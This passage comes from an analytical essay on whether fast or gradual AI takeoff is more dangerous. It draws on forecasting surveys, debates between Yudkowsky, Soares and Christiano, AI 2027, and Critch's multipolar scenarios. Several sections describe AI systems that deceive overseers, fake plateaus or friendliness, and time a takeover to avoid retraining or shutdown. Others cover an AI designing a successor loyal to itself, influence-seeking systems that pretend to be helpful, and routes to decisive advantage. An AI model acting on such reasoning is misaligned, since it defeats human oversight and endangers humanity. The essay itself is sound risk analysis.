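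On most of these accounts, a later date lowers the risk because researchers have longer to prepare. A gradual takeoff would help differently, by giving them time to study systems close to the dangerous ones. In *My AI Opinions*, a 2026 post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander estimates that the risk would be 20 points lower with a very good alignment team that has plenty of computing power and years to work than with a mediocre team that its company rushes. A fast takeoff could take away those years but would not necessarily make the team mediocre, so speed alone should account for less than the full 20 points.

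That difference is large compared with his overall estimate, which is also about 20%. The overall estimate is the chance he gives that the first AIs humans can't stop will want to eliminate humanity. If they don't, he sees a 30% chance that something else permanently limits humanity's potential, such as a regime with abhorrent values or a war on the way to superintelligence. Together, these estimates imply a 44% chance of existential catastrophe under Ord's broader definition.

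Another reason arrival date is a poor substitute for takeoff speed is that later AGI could bring a faster takeoff. McAleese lists a hardware overhang, a stock of computing power that builds up before anyone knows how to use it for AGI, among the things that could make delay more dangerous. Once someone learns how to use it, progress could be very abrupt. A forecaster could consistently believe that later AGI is safer, that fast takeoff is more dangerous, and that later AGI is more likely to bring a fast takeoff.

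### A year of 15% growth

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022 with 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, people with excellent forecasting records mostly on short-range political and economic questions. In a survey afterwards, the institute asked participants to assume that AGI or "transformative AI" had arrived by 2070. Rose Hadshar, writing with the institute, gives median answers for 78 superforecasters and between 21 and 23 AI experts.

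| Chance of extinction | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| By 2100, with no assumption about AI | 0.225% | 2% |
| By 2100, given AGI by 2070 | 1% | 6% |
| By 2100, given transformative AI by 2070 | 1% | 3% |
| By 2200, given AGI by 2070 | 3% | 7% |
| By 2200, given transformative AI by 2070 | 3% | 5% |

The survey defined AGI as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, or AI that transforms the world as profoundly. It defined transformative AI by growth alone, as AI that leads to a year in which inflation-adjusted world output exceeds its previous peak by more than 15%. The growth definition is the closest any of these surveys comes to Christiano's test. Output that doubles in four years must grow by about 19% or more in at least one of them, so either kind of takeoff would normally meet the 15% threshold. A single year of 16% growth followed by a return to normal would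 also meet it. The forecasts conditional on transformative AI therefore average over gradual takeoff, fast takeoff and part of the no-boom branch, so they can't show which is most dangerous.

The superforecasters' estimate more than quadrupled when they assumed either condition. Much of that increase is to be expected, because AI is unlikely to cause extinction if it never becomes very capable. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* gives the superforecasters' chance of AGI by 2070 as 13%. If they had thought AI could cause extinction by 2100 only if AGI arrived by 2070, their unconditional estimate of 0.225% would imply a conditional estimate of 0.225%/0.13, or 1.7%, which is higher than the 1% they gave.

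The wording may account for some of the increase too. The institute asked tournament participants for the chance that AI would cause extinction or leave fewer than 5,000 people alive, but it asked survey respondents for the chance of human extinction after AGI had arrived, without mentioning a cause. Superforecasters in the main tournament had put extinction from all causes at 1% by 2100, the same figure they later gave assuming AGI. Hadshar treats the survey answers as estimates of AI risk, and most respondents probably read the question that way, but anyone who took it literally would have included other causes of extinction and given a higher number.

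The superforecasters thought a year of 15% growth much less likely than AGI, at 3.75% by 2070. Multiplying that by their 1% risk gives about 0.04%, a sixth of their total risk of 0.225%. The other five sixths must come from futures in which output does not grow by 15% in any year up to 2070. AI might arrive after that date, or it might cause extinction without a boom. Medians from separate questions do not combine exactly, but the difference is large enough to suggest that these forecasters did not think catastrophe required explosive growth.

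The experts' estimate was 6% given AGI but only 3% given the year of rapid growth. This fits Veedrac's 2020 argument, since people usually have to survive for a while to see a boom. But the experts may equally have regarded full replacement of human labour as the more dramatic condition. A sample of 23 is too small to show which explanation is right.

### Rapid progress by 2030

*Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives more recent figures from the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a group of experts, superforecasters and members of the public whom the institute surveys repeatedly. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the panel estimated the chance of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years. The median expert gave a 0.08% chance by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100 if progress is slow, and 1%, 5% and 10% if it is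 rapid.

In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid scenario, it matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical tasks. Optimists and pessimists alike wrote that faster progress raises the risk because governments and society have less time to adapt. They disagreed about how severe the harm would be, and some expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules before anything killed a tenth of humanity.

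The timing of the risk complicates this explanation. Even in the rapid scenario, only one of the ten percentage points falls before the end of 2030, and five fall after 2050. The experts seem to have thought that powerful AI would remain dangerous for decades after it arrived, since they should have put more of the risk early if they had mainly feared a disaster during the transition. That lasting danger depends more on how capable AI is than on how suddenly it became so.

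The two scenarios differ in more than speed. Each specifies what AI can do at the end of 2030, so the rapid one combines early arrival, high capability and fast change. World output could be growing quickly or slowly in either. The slow scenario may also not be very slow. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's*, a critique from November 2025, objected that even the panel's slowest scenario had respondents imagining something close to AGI. If so, the fivefold difference compares rapid progress with fairly rapid progress, and a world with slower progress might be safer still.

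These answers also cannot be combined into an overall risk, because that would require the experts' probability of each scenario. The panel instead asked them what share of its members would choose each scenario as the best description of 2030, and the average expert expected 23% to choose the rapid one. An expert who is certain that AI will end up halfway between two scenarios might expect the panel to split evenly between them without believing that either has a 50% chance.

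Ten per cent by 2100 is still far higher than the tournament superforecasters' estimate, but the two figures are hard to compare. A catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity need not be existential, since people could recover from it, and the panel's definition would exclude a lasting AI takeover that killed nobody.

### Revenue as a sign of what is coming

Christiano thought AI revenue was probably the largest unknown in forecasting takeoff, so news about revenue might change people's views of the risk.

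For *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters between May 2022 and October 2023 about events that would change their estimates of AI-caused extinction by 2100. They turned the answers into 75 precise questions, including one about deep-learning revenue doubling every two years. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how high they would put the extinction risk if it did or didn't happen.

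The researchers ranked the questions by "value of information", which measures how far the answer can be expected to move a forecast. In its simplest form,

value = P(E) × |P(X | E) − P(X)| + P(not E) × |P(X | not E) − P(X)|

where X is extinction and E is the event. Each bar-enclosed term is the size of a change in the forecast, whichever direction it goes.

Suppose a forecaster puts the probability of extinction at 10%. An event with an even chance of happening would move her to 15% if it happened and 5% if it didn't, so its value is five percentage points. An event with a 1% chance of happening that would move her to 50% has a value of only 0.8 points, because it almost certainly won't happen, and learning that it didn't would hardly change her forecast.

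To make these values comparable, McCaslin and colleagues divided each one by the highest value any question could have, which is the value of learning whether extinction happens. On the simple measure, that maximum is 18 points for this forecaster, so her first event is worth 28% of the maximum and her second about 4%.

The revenue question scored 1.68% of the maximum on average, which placed it third among the 23 questions in the main comparison. The best of the ten popular questions from forecasting sites scored 0.28%. The highest-scoring question, at 6.34%, was about AI causing large-scale deaths and the authorities responding ineffectively. The second, at 3.55%, was about AI systems depriving large numbers of people of their assets, votes or freedom of movement.

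So these superforecasters expected to learn more from news about revenue than from the answers to most AI questions, but still expected it to resolve less than 2% of their uncertainty. The score also doesn't show whether fast revenue growth would have worried them because AI was advancing quickly, or reassured them because the world would have time to react. Only eight superforecasters took part, and they gave some of their answers in under a minute.

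### Disagreement about how fast the world changes

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people sceptical of AI risk, mostly superforecasters, and 11 experts concerned about it. They spent eight weeks reading, arguing and looking for the source of their disagreement. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31. Over the project, the sceptics' median estimate of the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%.

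The two groups' forecasts were much closer over a longer period. The institute asked how likely AI was to do severe harm within the next thousand years, through extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being. The sceptics said 30% and the concerned group said 40%.

Different timelines for powerful AI can't explain the disagreement. Both groups gave about a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. But the concerned group's median forecast for when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, even with very capable machines. The concerned group thought more about what has happened to other large animals when humans arrived.

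Expected speed therefore explains part of the gap. The sceptics' 30% over a thousand years is close to the concerned group's figure, but if that risk built up at a constant rate, the risk by 2100 would be roughly 2.7%, which is far below it. That is still more than twenty times the 0.12% the sceptics actually gave for existential catastrophe by 2100. Some of the remaining difference must come from the outcomes each question covered, since the thousand-year question included harms much milder than extinction or permanent collapse. The sceptics also doubted that AI systems would often develop goals that lead to extinction, thought that killing every last person would remain difficult, and had more faith in society's response.

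Slower change did not make the sceptics think that AI would be safe in the long run, because they expected much of the harm to come later. Such a delay lowers a forecast with a deadline even if the eventual risk is the same. Suppose a fast takeoff and a gradual one each carry a 30% risk of eventual catastrophe, but the fast one brings all of it before 2100 and the gradual one only a third. Forecasts up to 2100 would then be 30% and 10%, and fast takeoff would look three times as dangerous. The panel's 2026 figures all have deadlines, so they may partly reflect such a delay. The 2020 poll set no date for catastrophe, so delay can't explain its ten-point gap.

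## The view that a sudden jump is much more dangerous

The 2020 poll's respondents put the risk about ten points higher for a fast takeoff than for a gradual one. Some researchers think the true gap is much larger because a sudden jump would give people only one attempt to control a dangerous system. It would also skip the clumsy systems whose failures might have alarmed people. They add that a jump would turn a small lead into overwhelming power and happen too fast for governments and other institutions to keep up. Most of these researchers mean a jump in what AI can do, which may not raise world output right away.

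### One attempt

Eliezer Yudkowsky set out the first reason in *AGI Ruin* (2022), an essay on the website of MIRI, the research institute he co-founded. Engineers usually get things right by watching early versions fail. They can do this with weak AI, but once a system can kill everyone, a failure of alignment leaves nobody to learn from it. Alignment methods must therefore work the first time anyone runs such a system, which Yudkowsky calls the "first critical try". He thinks most of the danger comes from this requirement. He expects that with a hundred years and unlimited retries, people would find out which ideas work, and that these would look simple in hindsight.

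Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares use an example to explain why earlier tests might mislead. It comes from online material for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, reproduced in a comment on *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*. Suppose you are considering making your co-worker Bob dictator of your country, and first try him out as mock dictator of your town. He behaves well, but the townspeople can still beat him up, so you have learned little about what he would do with an army. Similarly, an AI in a laboratory has no realistic chance of taking over, so its good behaviour there is weak evidence about what it would do if it had one.

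Soares, in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), predicts that the danger will arrive at a particular moment, the "sharp left turn", when an AI begins to perform well far outside its training, in fields such as physics, bioengineering and psychology. He argues that its abilities improve together because accurate reasoning helps with nearly every task, but that nothing comparable pulls its goals towards what its makers want. They may have trained it to accept being switched off, and it may have done so in every test. But a more capable version can work out that staying switched on serves almost any goal, and then stop accepting being switched off.

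Soares's main evidence is human evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who left more descendants, and it gave them appetites for food and sex. Once people could reason in general terms, they kept those appetites and invented contraception instead of adopting reproduction as their goal. Soares adds that the argument does not require an AI to rewrite itself, since humans outstripped other animals without being able to redesign their own brains.

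Yudkowsky thinks a rapid gain in ability would break many safeguards at about the same time. Researchers who could have dealt with ten failures spread over ten years would face all ten in a month.

Christiano responded in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He accepts that the first critical try has to succeed, but he thinks researchers can learn useful things before it. They can build small models of alignment failures and test ways of reading what happens inside a network. He also doesn't expect a drastic leap from weak systems to strong ones, because developers can keep training for good behaviour as intelligence gradually rises. He considers animal breeding a better analogy for AI training than natural selection. He thinks humans carefully bred for friendliness would quite likely stay friendly across the range of behaviour we now see, though the method might fail far beyond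 that range.

Some people go further and claim that alignment generalises better than capabilities do. *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, a review of the debate, traces part of the disagreement to different assumptions about how closely people will supervise AI and how much AI will learn on its own. Its conclusion is mostly pessimistic.

A hypothetical example shows how much the size of the jump could matter. Suppose an alignment method has ten hidden flaws. Each becomes detectable at a random point between the capability of today's systems and the level at which a flaw is fatal, and researchers fix every flaw they detect. If the last system they study is 95% of the way to the fatal level, the chance that no flaw remains is 0.95^10, or 60%. If it is only halfway there, the chance is 0.5^10, or about 0.1%.

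Yudkowsky would object that some flaws can't appear early, because an AI has no reason to attempt a takeover until it expects to succeed. Suppose two of the ten flaws are of this kind, and researchers have an even chance of foreseeing and fixing both. The chance of success is then 33% with the small step and 0.2% with the large one. The jump is still far worse, but even the small step usually fails. On this view, the first critical try is hard to get right at any speed, and a jump makes it harder by widening the gap between the last system people could safely test and the first one they couldn't.

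### Fewer warning shots

If an AI system tried to deceive people and did it badly, they could study it and show it to anyone who doubted the danger. *Continuity Assumptions*, a 2022 post, argues that such systems will exist if abilities grow smoothly. Developers could repeatedly give a model tests designed to tempt it into deception during training, and stop training when the results became alarming. If the model instead went from hopeless at deception to unbeatable in one step, the tests would never show anything in between.

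One commenter on that post objected that smooth growth guarantees very little. Someone might invent a training method that takes an AI from the level of a preschool child to superintelligence in 24 hours. The AI would pass through every intermediate level, but nobody would have time to respond. The commenter expected even two years to make little difference, because the remaining safety problems would be hard and competition would rule out a pause, but thought thirty years would help.

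The post's author answered that developers control the training run and can halt it near human level. Another commenter pointed out that a hostile AI might fake a plateau at about that level. By then both sides were arguing about how quickly people can notice a change and act on it, and in that respect a very rapid continuous increase in capability is as bad as a sudden jump.

A harder objection is that a capable AI would hide its intentions in a gradual takeoff too. Bostrom's takeover story, as summarised in *Superintelligence 8*, includes a stage of covert preparation in which the AI pretends to be friendly. Yudkowsky has said that "slow motion doom" would look like a period in which an AI completely conceals its hostile acts. If they are right, the extra years in a gradual takeoff might not bring any more warnings.

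Christiano doubts that an AI could hold back in this way, because developers train systems to do impressive things, and that training weeds out any system that conceals its abilities. An alignment researcher in the discussion of *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* also thought perfect concealment unlikely, because successive models would have to hide their aims without a single slip while still making mistakes at everything else, and early models would have to wait for a later one to act. The researcher expected to see increasingly large failures, though people might explain them away.

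Another participant suggested that an AI might attempt a takeover right away, even with only a 10% chance of success, if it expected more powerful AIs to come along later. Takeoff speed would then affect whether it waits. Suppose the same system would have a 90% chance of success by the end of the takeoff. If the takeoff is gradual and the system has only a 5% chance of lasting until then without its makers retraining or replacing it, waiting gives it a 4.5% chance of success (0.05 × 0.9). It does better to act now, and it will probably fail where people can see it. If the takeoff will be over in weeks and the system has an 80% chance of lasting, waiting gives it a 72% chance. It then does better to wait, and the first attempt anyone sees will probably succeed.

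This gives a reason to expect more warning shots in a gradual takeoff, even from systems that plan ahead. The reasoning fails if each system expects its successors to share its goals, because it could then accept being replaced without giving up those goals. Warning shots would also reduce the risk only if people responded to them, and people have a mixed record of responding to warnings.

### A lead of a few months

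Bostrom sorted takeoffs by length because he thought length determined what people could do. In a slow takeoff, they have time to adapt and build new institutions. A moderate one, lasting months or years, gives them some chance to react but little time to test different approaches. In a fast one, *Superintelligence* warns, "nobody need even notice anything unusual before the game is already lost", so the outcome depends on preparations already in place.

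He thought a fast or moderate takeoff more likely than a slow one. Katja Grace, who led an online reading group on the book in 2014, sets out his reasoning in *Superintelligence 6*. It starts from an equation:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Bostrom expected effort to rise once AI reached human level, first because investors would rush to fund it and then because the AI would do more of the work. Beyond a point he called "crossover", most of the improvement comes from the AI. If recalcitrance stays level or falls, each improvement then speeds up the next.

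Grace thought the case for reaching crossover quickly was weak. She imagined Google making its search engine 10% faster. If Google's own staff spend 0.5% of their working hours searching, they would save only 0.05% of their time, and the next improvement would arrive barely sooner. A project must supply a very large share of what it needs before this kind of feedback matters. James Fodor, in *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2*, called it absurd to suppose that research could take AI from below human level to far above it in hours or days.

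Few people still defend the idea of an overnight jump, according to 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*. Its faster scenarios involve an intelligence explosion lasting 3 to 12 months. That would be a moderate takeoff in Bostrom's scheme, but it may be fast enough for the third reason to apply, which is that rapid progress magnifies any lead one developer already has.

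Suppose two developers follow the same path, one six months behind the other, and capability doubles at a steady rate. The leader is then 2^(L/d) times as capable as the follower, where L is the lead and d is the doubling time.

| Time for capability to double | Advantage from a six-month lead |
|---|---|
| 2 years | 1.2 times |
| 6 months | 2 times |
| 2 months | 8 times |
| 1 month | 64 times |

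The lead is the same in every row, but it is a commercial advantage when progress is slow and might become what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage when progress is very rapid. *Superintelligence* argues that reaching strong superintelligence a few months early could be enough to suppress every rival. 80,000 Hours imagines one company acquiring 10 or 100 times the intellectual capacity of today's entire scientific community while daily life is still much as it is now.

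If that AI is misaligned, no comparable system exists to stop it. If it obeys its owners, they might impose a permanent dictatorship, which could also count as an existential catastrophe under Ord's definition.

Commenting on Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), Christiano objected that one project is tiny compared with the world. A team with a billion-dollar budget that became 10,000 times more productive would still produce only a modest share of world output. After a 1,000-fold increase, it would be smaller than the world's armed forces. He thought governments were more likely to seize a dominant firm's assets than the firm was to seize other people's.

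Other members of the reading group pointed out that Cortés and Pizarro conquered empires of millions with a few hundred men each. The comparison is loose because the Spanish also had local allies and brought diseases to which the Aztecs and Incas had no immunity. Kokotajlo replied that an AI could recruit human allies too, perhaps by advising one side in a war.

Christiano accepted one route to decisive advantage. If the world suddenly discovered that AI research was worth far more than anything else, a company with 0.01% of the world's resources could find itself with 90%. The change would have to be fast and also surprise most people, because investors and governments who saw it coming would bid for those resources early or take control of them. He thought clearer public communication could greatly reduce the danger, which would not be true if speed alone were the problem.

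A large lead might also make the world safer, because a developer that is a year ahead can stop for most of that year to check its work, while two developers who are level can't unless they trust each other. Yudkowsky replies that the lead runs out. He expects five other developers to be able to destroy the world two years after the first one can. A pause therefore helps only if the leader solves the problem in time or finds a way to stop everyone else. He thinks stopping them would take a drastic act, carried out with a very powerful AI. Christiano regards that plan as toxic, since other states would correctly see a company with such power as a threat to their existence.

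Rapid progress strengthens the leader's position, but its staff have the same six months to think in every row of the table above.

### Institutions that keep their old pace

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that AI-driven research will raise large questions much faster than human institutions can settle them. These include what rights digital minds have, who owns newly valuable resources in space and how to stop AI from distorting what people believe. Societies normally approach such questions through long debate and trial and error, but there would not be time for either in an intelligence explosion.

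80,000 Hours asks readers to imagine that people made every discovery of the twentieth century between 1900 and 1910. Legislators drafting a law in 1901 would then have the technology of 1910 and might be worrying about the first aeroplanes. If the law took three years to come into force, it would take effect in 1904, when people already had radar and knew how to split the atom. A smooth tenfold acceleration would be enough to leave the law this far behind, without any sudden jump, and so would a smaller acceleration if the institution were slower.

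MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that aligned superintelligence could help people settle some of the questions it raises. But others will arise before such a system exists, and people may need to reach certain agreements in advance. For example, countries and companies have more reason to promise to share power while nobody knows who will come out ahead.

The fourth reason leads to existential catastrophe less directly than the others. A late law on digital rights would be bad, but people could amend it. Slow institutions threaten humanity's long-term potential only if early decisions are hard to reverse, or if the institutions fail to stop an AI takeover they might otherwise have prevented.

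### Counting AI labour as time

Christiano thinks it is a mistake to measure time by the calendar, as the arguments above do. He expects AI to become useful for alignment research well before it is catastrophically dangerous, at first by helping in small ways to suggest ideas, find problems in them and propose changes. He thinks that by the time AI can double the pace of AI research overall, it will be able to speed up alignment research greatly. A one-year takeoff might then include many years' worth of safety work.

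The number of years depends on how much of that work still needs people. Suppose that AI does its part of any research ten times faster than humans did, and that humans must still do a fifth of the safety work at their old speed. Safety research then moves about 3.6 times as fast as before (1 / (0.2 + 0.8/10)). If capabilities research needs humans for only a twentieth of the work, it moves about 6.9 times as fast (1 / (0.05 + 0.95/10)). In one calendar year, researchers would do 3.6 years' worth of safety work, but the systems they had to make safe would have advanced by 6.9 years.

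These numbers are invented, and safety could instead advance faster than capabilities if developers assigned most of their AI workers to safety or slowed capabilities work until safety caught up. But the calculation shows that safety could fall behind even if Christiano is right about the timing.

The work also has to be trustworthy. Yudkowsky argues in the MIRI essay that people can't safely check the plans of a system much smarter than they are, because it may exploit facts they don't know. Christiano replies that in almost every field, checking a solution is much easier than finding one. Each could be right about different tasks. Programmers can tell there is a bug when a program crashes, but a subtly flawed method for aligning the next AI may look fine until that AI is powerful.

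### *AI 2027* as a worked case

Kokotajlo, Lifland, Scott Alexander and two colleagues wrote *AI 2027* in 2025. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, month by month, and has two endings that branch from a single decision.

In the AI 2027 scenario, OpenBrain has an AI in March 2027 that writes code better than its best engineers, and it runs about 200,000 copies. By the summer, most of its human researchers have little left to contribute. In September it has Agent-4, which is better at AI research than any person. About 300,000 copies work at more than 50 times human speed, so each does roughly a year of work every week.

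OpenBrain's safety staff then find signs that Agent-4 has been deceiving them about its alignment research. In October someone leaks the evidence to the press. A committee of company executives and government officials has to decide what to do, while a Chinese competitor is about two months behind.

In the first ending, they make superficial fixes and carry on. Agent-4 designs its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's goals instead of the company's. Agent-5 is persuasive and extremely useful, and within months officials rely on it for nearly everything. By the time the AIs kill almost everyone in 2030, after a huge industrial boom, people have long since lost any real chance of preventing it. The committee makes its decision only about seven months after coding is first fully automated.

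The story supports some of the four reasons better than others. People do get a warning from a system that cannot yet take over. The warning fails to save them because the rival is so close and the committee must choose before the evidence is conclusive. AI labour doesn't save them either. At 50 times human speed, the two-month lead would give each copy more than eight years of working time, but the committee has reason to distrust those copies.

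The second ending begins with the same leak. This time the committee cuts off the shared memory that the copies of Agent-4 use to communicate and brings in many outside researchers. They catch Agent-4 lying by questioning copies separately, and they shut it down. They then return to an older, weaker model and build new systems from it. These systems reason in English that their overseers can read. The government also gives OpenBrain the computing power of other American companies so that the company can slow down without losing its lead.

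OpenBrain still reaches superintelligence by about April 2028, only a few months later than in the first ending. Both endings would count as moderate takeoffs in Bostrom's scheme. The extra months matter because people use them to put far more researchers on alignment, abandon a system that has deceived them, and give up some capability so that they can read the AI's reasoning.

The slower ending also depends on concentrating power. OpenBrain can pause because it has a lead, which the government enlarges, and afterwards a very small group controls the most powerful technology in history. The difficulty of alignment in the story is an assumption, so the story is not evidence of how often a pause of a few months would work.

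### What depends on speed

*AI 2027* combines rapid change, large leaps in capability between systems and one dominant developer. A forecaster asked about fast takeoff may picture all three together, but they don't have to occur together.

| Reason for concern | What makes it worse |
|---|---|
| One attempt | A large gap between the last system people can safely test and the first dangerous one |
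| Fewer warning shots | The same gap, or any change quicker than people can react to |
| Decisive strategic advantage | One developer's lead, which rapid progress magnifies, and surprise |
| Slow institutions | Speed itself, with or without a jump |

Only the last of these reasons follows from speed alone. In a smooth takeoff lasting a year, legislators would struggle to keep up, but researchers might still test many intermediate systems, and a dozen developers might remain equally advanced throughout. In a takeoff lasting ten years, one laboratory could make a secret breakthrough in the ninth year. For the first three reasons, the ten-year takeoff could be more dangerous.

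People disagree about how much the first reason depends on a jump. *Continuity Assumptions* lists thirteen of the numbered points in Yudkowsky's essay, including the first critical try, as relying heavily on discontinuity. A critic replied that several of them depend on the order in which abilities arrive. If AI becomes able to kill everyone before it becomes able to protect people from other dangerous AI, people face a dangerous period however gradually AI improves.

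Christiano's test measures none of this directly. Someone who accepts all four reasons should consider fast takeoff riskier than gradual takeoff, but how much riskier depends on how likely she thinks a one-year doubling of output is to come with a jump or a dominant developer.

### Barnett's case for low risk without jumps

Matthew Barnett, who collected the competing definitions of takeoff, has reached a reassuring conclusion from the same premises. In 2023 he gave a single-digit percentage chance that AI would suddenly take over and quickly kill everyone. He expected AI to improve at almost everything, possibly very fast, but he did not expect another jump in general ability much larger than the one from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, two OpenAI models released within months of each other.

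Researchers would then have a fair idea of what the next systems could do and how they might be dangerous. Before any of them could take over, politicians would pass wide-reaching laws that let governments monitor computing power and software. Companies would spend billions of dollars on safety to pass government audits and win the public's trust, and people would hand important decisions to AI only once they were comfortable with it. Barnett also expected alignment to be manageable. He thought training would usually produce systems that really behave well, because being good is simpler than lying. Auditors would miss some misalignment, but most of it would be slight.

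The argument depends not only on the absence of jumps but also on governments acting before the danger is obvious and auditors catching the serious cases of misalignment. Christiano also expects fairly continuous progress, yet he thinks humanity could fail badly at even basic challenges, and he wrote in 2022 that the world's response to COVID had lowered his confidence further. Lawfare's review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book lists what happens before the first superhuman AI as one of three questions the book leaves open. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) have also criticised the book, which they treat as the closest thing to a standard case for AI doom.

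Barnett's single-digit estimate covers only a sudden and deadly takeover. He gave a higher one for human extinction or loss of control from any cause, especially over very long periods. In the outcome he thought most likely, competition eventually pushes people to give AI nearly every job, including management, and they retire on generous welfare payments while AI effectively runs the world. He has also described how this could go wrong, with the AIs' values drifting until they decide to stop obeying people, perhaps only years or decades after AGI arrives. He put the chance of that below 50%, mainly because people could use AI to foresee it. The 2020 poll's 37% for gradual takeoff covers every kind of existential catastrophe, so his single-digit estimate doesn't contradict it.

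## The view that gradual growth leaves most of the danger in place

In the future Barnett thinks most likely, people lose control of the world without any sudden jump. Other researchers, including Christiano, whose test separates gradual from fast takeoff, regard slow losses of control as a large part of the danger. They expect a four-year doubling of world output to lower the risk only modestly, or to change the form a catastrophe takes.

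In *Davidson on takeoff speeds*, Scott Alexander compares gradual AI progress to the face of Mount Everest, which has no sudden breaks but which nobody would want to ski down.

### Goals that people can measure

Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) describes two ways for humanity to lose control over the course of several years. The first stems from a limitation of machine learning, which works best on goals that people can measure quickly. Trying thousands of messages can show which ones persuade Bob to vote for Alice, but this kind of trial and error is little use for helping Bob work out whether he should vote for her, because there is no quick way to measure whether he decided well.

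Organisations already pursue measurable substitutes, such as profit or low reported crime, for what people want. More capable AI would pursue these substitutes much harder. A police force can reduce reported crime by preventing crimes, but also by suppressing complaints and hiding its own failures. At first people would notice such tricks and choose better measures. Later the tricks would become too complicated for anyone to follow, and people would have to hand over improving the measures to AI systems that also pursue measurable goals. Christiano expects no clear moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong, partly because people really will be getting richer for a while.

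He also expects some countries to slow down and then fall behind. If two economies start at the same size, and one doubles every four years while the other grows 3% a year, the slower one will be less than a third the size of its rival after eight years. If the rival doubles every year instead, the gap becomes that wide in about 21 months. A gradual takeoff gives the cautious country longer to find allies or change its policy, but it still falls far behind if it stays cautious.

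### Systems that seek influence

Christiano's second route involves AI systems that seek influence for their own purposes. Training tries out a huge number of behaviours and keeps those that score well. A system that seeks influence has good reason to score well, because people use and trust systems that do. Rewarding systems for seeming helpful therefore also rewards those that only pretend to be helpful.

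He didn't know how common such systems would be. Training changes a system in small steps, so it might acquire roughly the right goals before it is clever enough to fake them. Still, he thought it very plausible that influence-seeking would appear by default. He also thought it possible, though less likely, that it would appear almost every time, even if developers tried hard to prevent it.

Influence-seeking systems would begin by making money for their owners and giving sensible advice. Now and then one would fail badly, as when an automated company takes its customers' money and disappears. Eventually people would depend on so much automation that they could not recover if many systems failed together. A war or a serious cyberattack might then start a chain of failures. The systems would have more to gain from controlling the aftermath than from continuing to behave well, so they would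 stop cooperating.

An invented example shows why correlation between the failures matters. A country relies on five automated systems, each with a 2% chance of failing in a given year, and it can recover unless all five fail. If the failures are independent, the chance of losing all five is 0.02^5, or about one in 300 million. If half of each system's failures come from a shared cause that disables all five, the chance is about one in a hundred. Each system is equally reliable in both cases, so engineers testing them one at a time would notice no difference.

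A gradual takeoff would give people time to see isolated failures and fix them. Christiano worried that fixing them could backfire, because people who are good at stopping small failures may never experience a medium-sized one that persuades them to do more. He considered fast takeoff an important risk factor, but wrote that he was "scared even if we have several years". If takeoff were fast enough, he expected much the same problems to arise inside one AI laboratory before AI had spread through the economy.

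### Critch's production web

Andrew Critch, another AI safety researcher, thinks humanity could die out without any single system or person being responsible. His *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021) describes a scenario in which software automates management. Companies that use the software make decisions faster, and the others fall behind. The most automated companies begin trading mainly with one another, until they form a "production web" that can mine, build and sell without help from companies run by humans.

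People receive large amounts of cheap goods, which makes it hard to bring a legal case against the companies, because competition law is based mainly on whether consumers benefit. By the time everyone agrees that the companies' aims are incompatible with human survival, people depend on the companies for basic needs and can't shut them down. The companies keep using up or destroying things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland and drinking water.

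Critch then changes the details so that engineers lose their jobs before managers do, or banks automate instead of being bypassed, and the ending stays the same. He calls this a "robust agent-agnostic process" and compares it to a group of friends walking to a restaurant. If one wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up, no matter who is in front. Similarly, if one company refuses to automate, competitors take its place. Critch therefore thinks that aligning or shutting down a single company's AI would not be enough, and that people would also have to reduce the competitive pressure.

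In his fast version, automated organisations have deals with almost every major company by day 150, and in the second year they are covering the planet with factories that build more factories. He asks readers not to concentrate on the difference in speed between this and his slow version, though he concedes that speed matters in war. Two countries with automated retaliation systems could destroy each other over a malfunction before anyone could intervene. A slow war would give peacemakers more chances, but it could also kill everyone if both sides kept building more lethal robots.

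Rapid, smooth growth helps the production web, because voters have little reason to close down companies that make them richer every year. Critch's account is weakest in the step from automation to harm. A company whose AI faithfully served its shareholders could automate just as completely and compete just as well, then spend its profits on things people want. In his stories, the companies are misaligned as well as competitive, because their real objectives are hidden in networks trained for profitable business. Better alignment might therefore prevent more of the harm than he suggests.

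*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) quotes a 2024 estimate by Critch, who gave an additional 50% chance that humanity would gradually hand control to AGI after its development, in a way that led to extinction. He placed four fifths of that probability between 2030 and 2040. His estimate for this one route is higher than the 37% that respondents to the 2020 poll gave, on average, for existential catastrophe of any kind in a gradual takeoff.

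### Institutions that no longer need people

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose control even if every AI system did what its owner asked. In their view, economies, governments and cultures serve people as well as they do partly because people deliberately influence them, for example by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. They think the larger reason is that these institutions have never been able to work without people.

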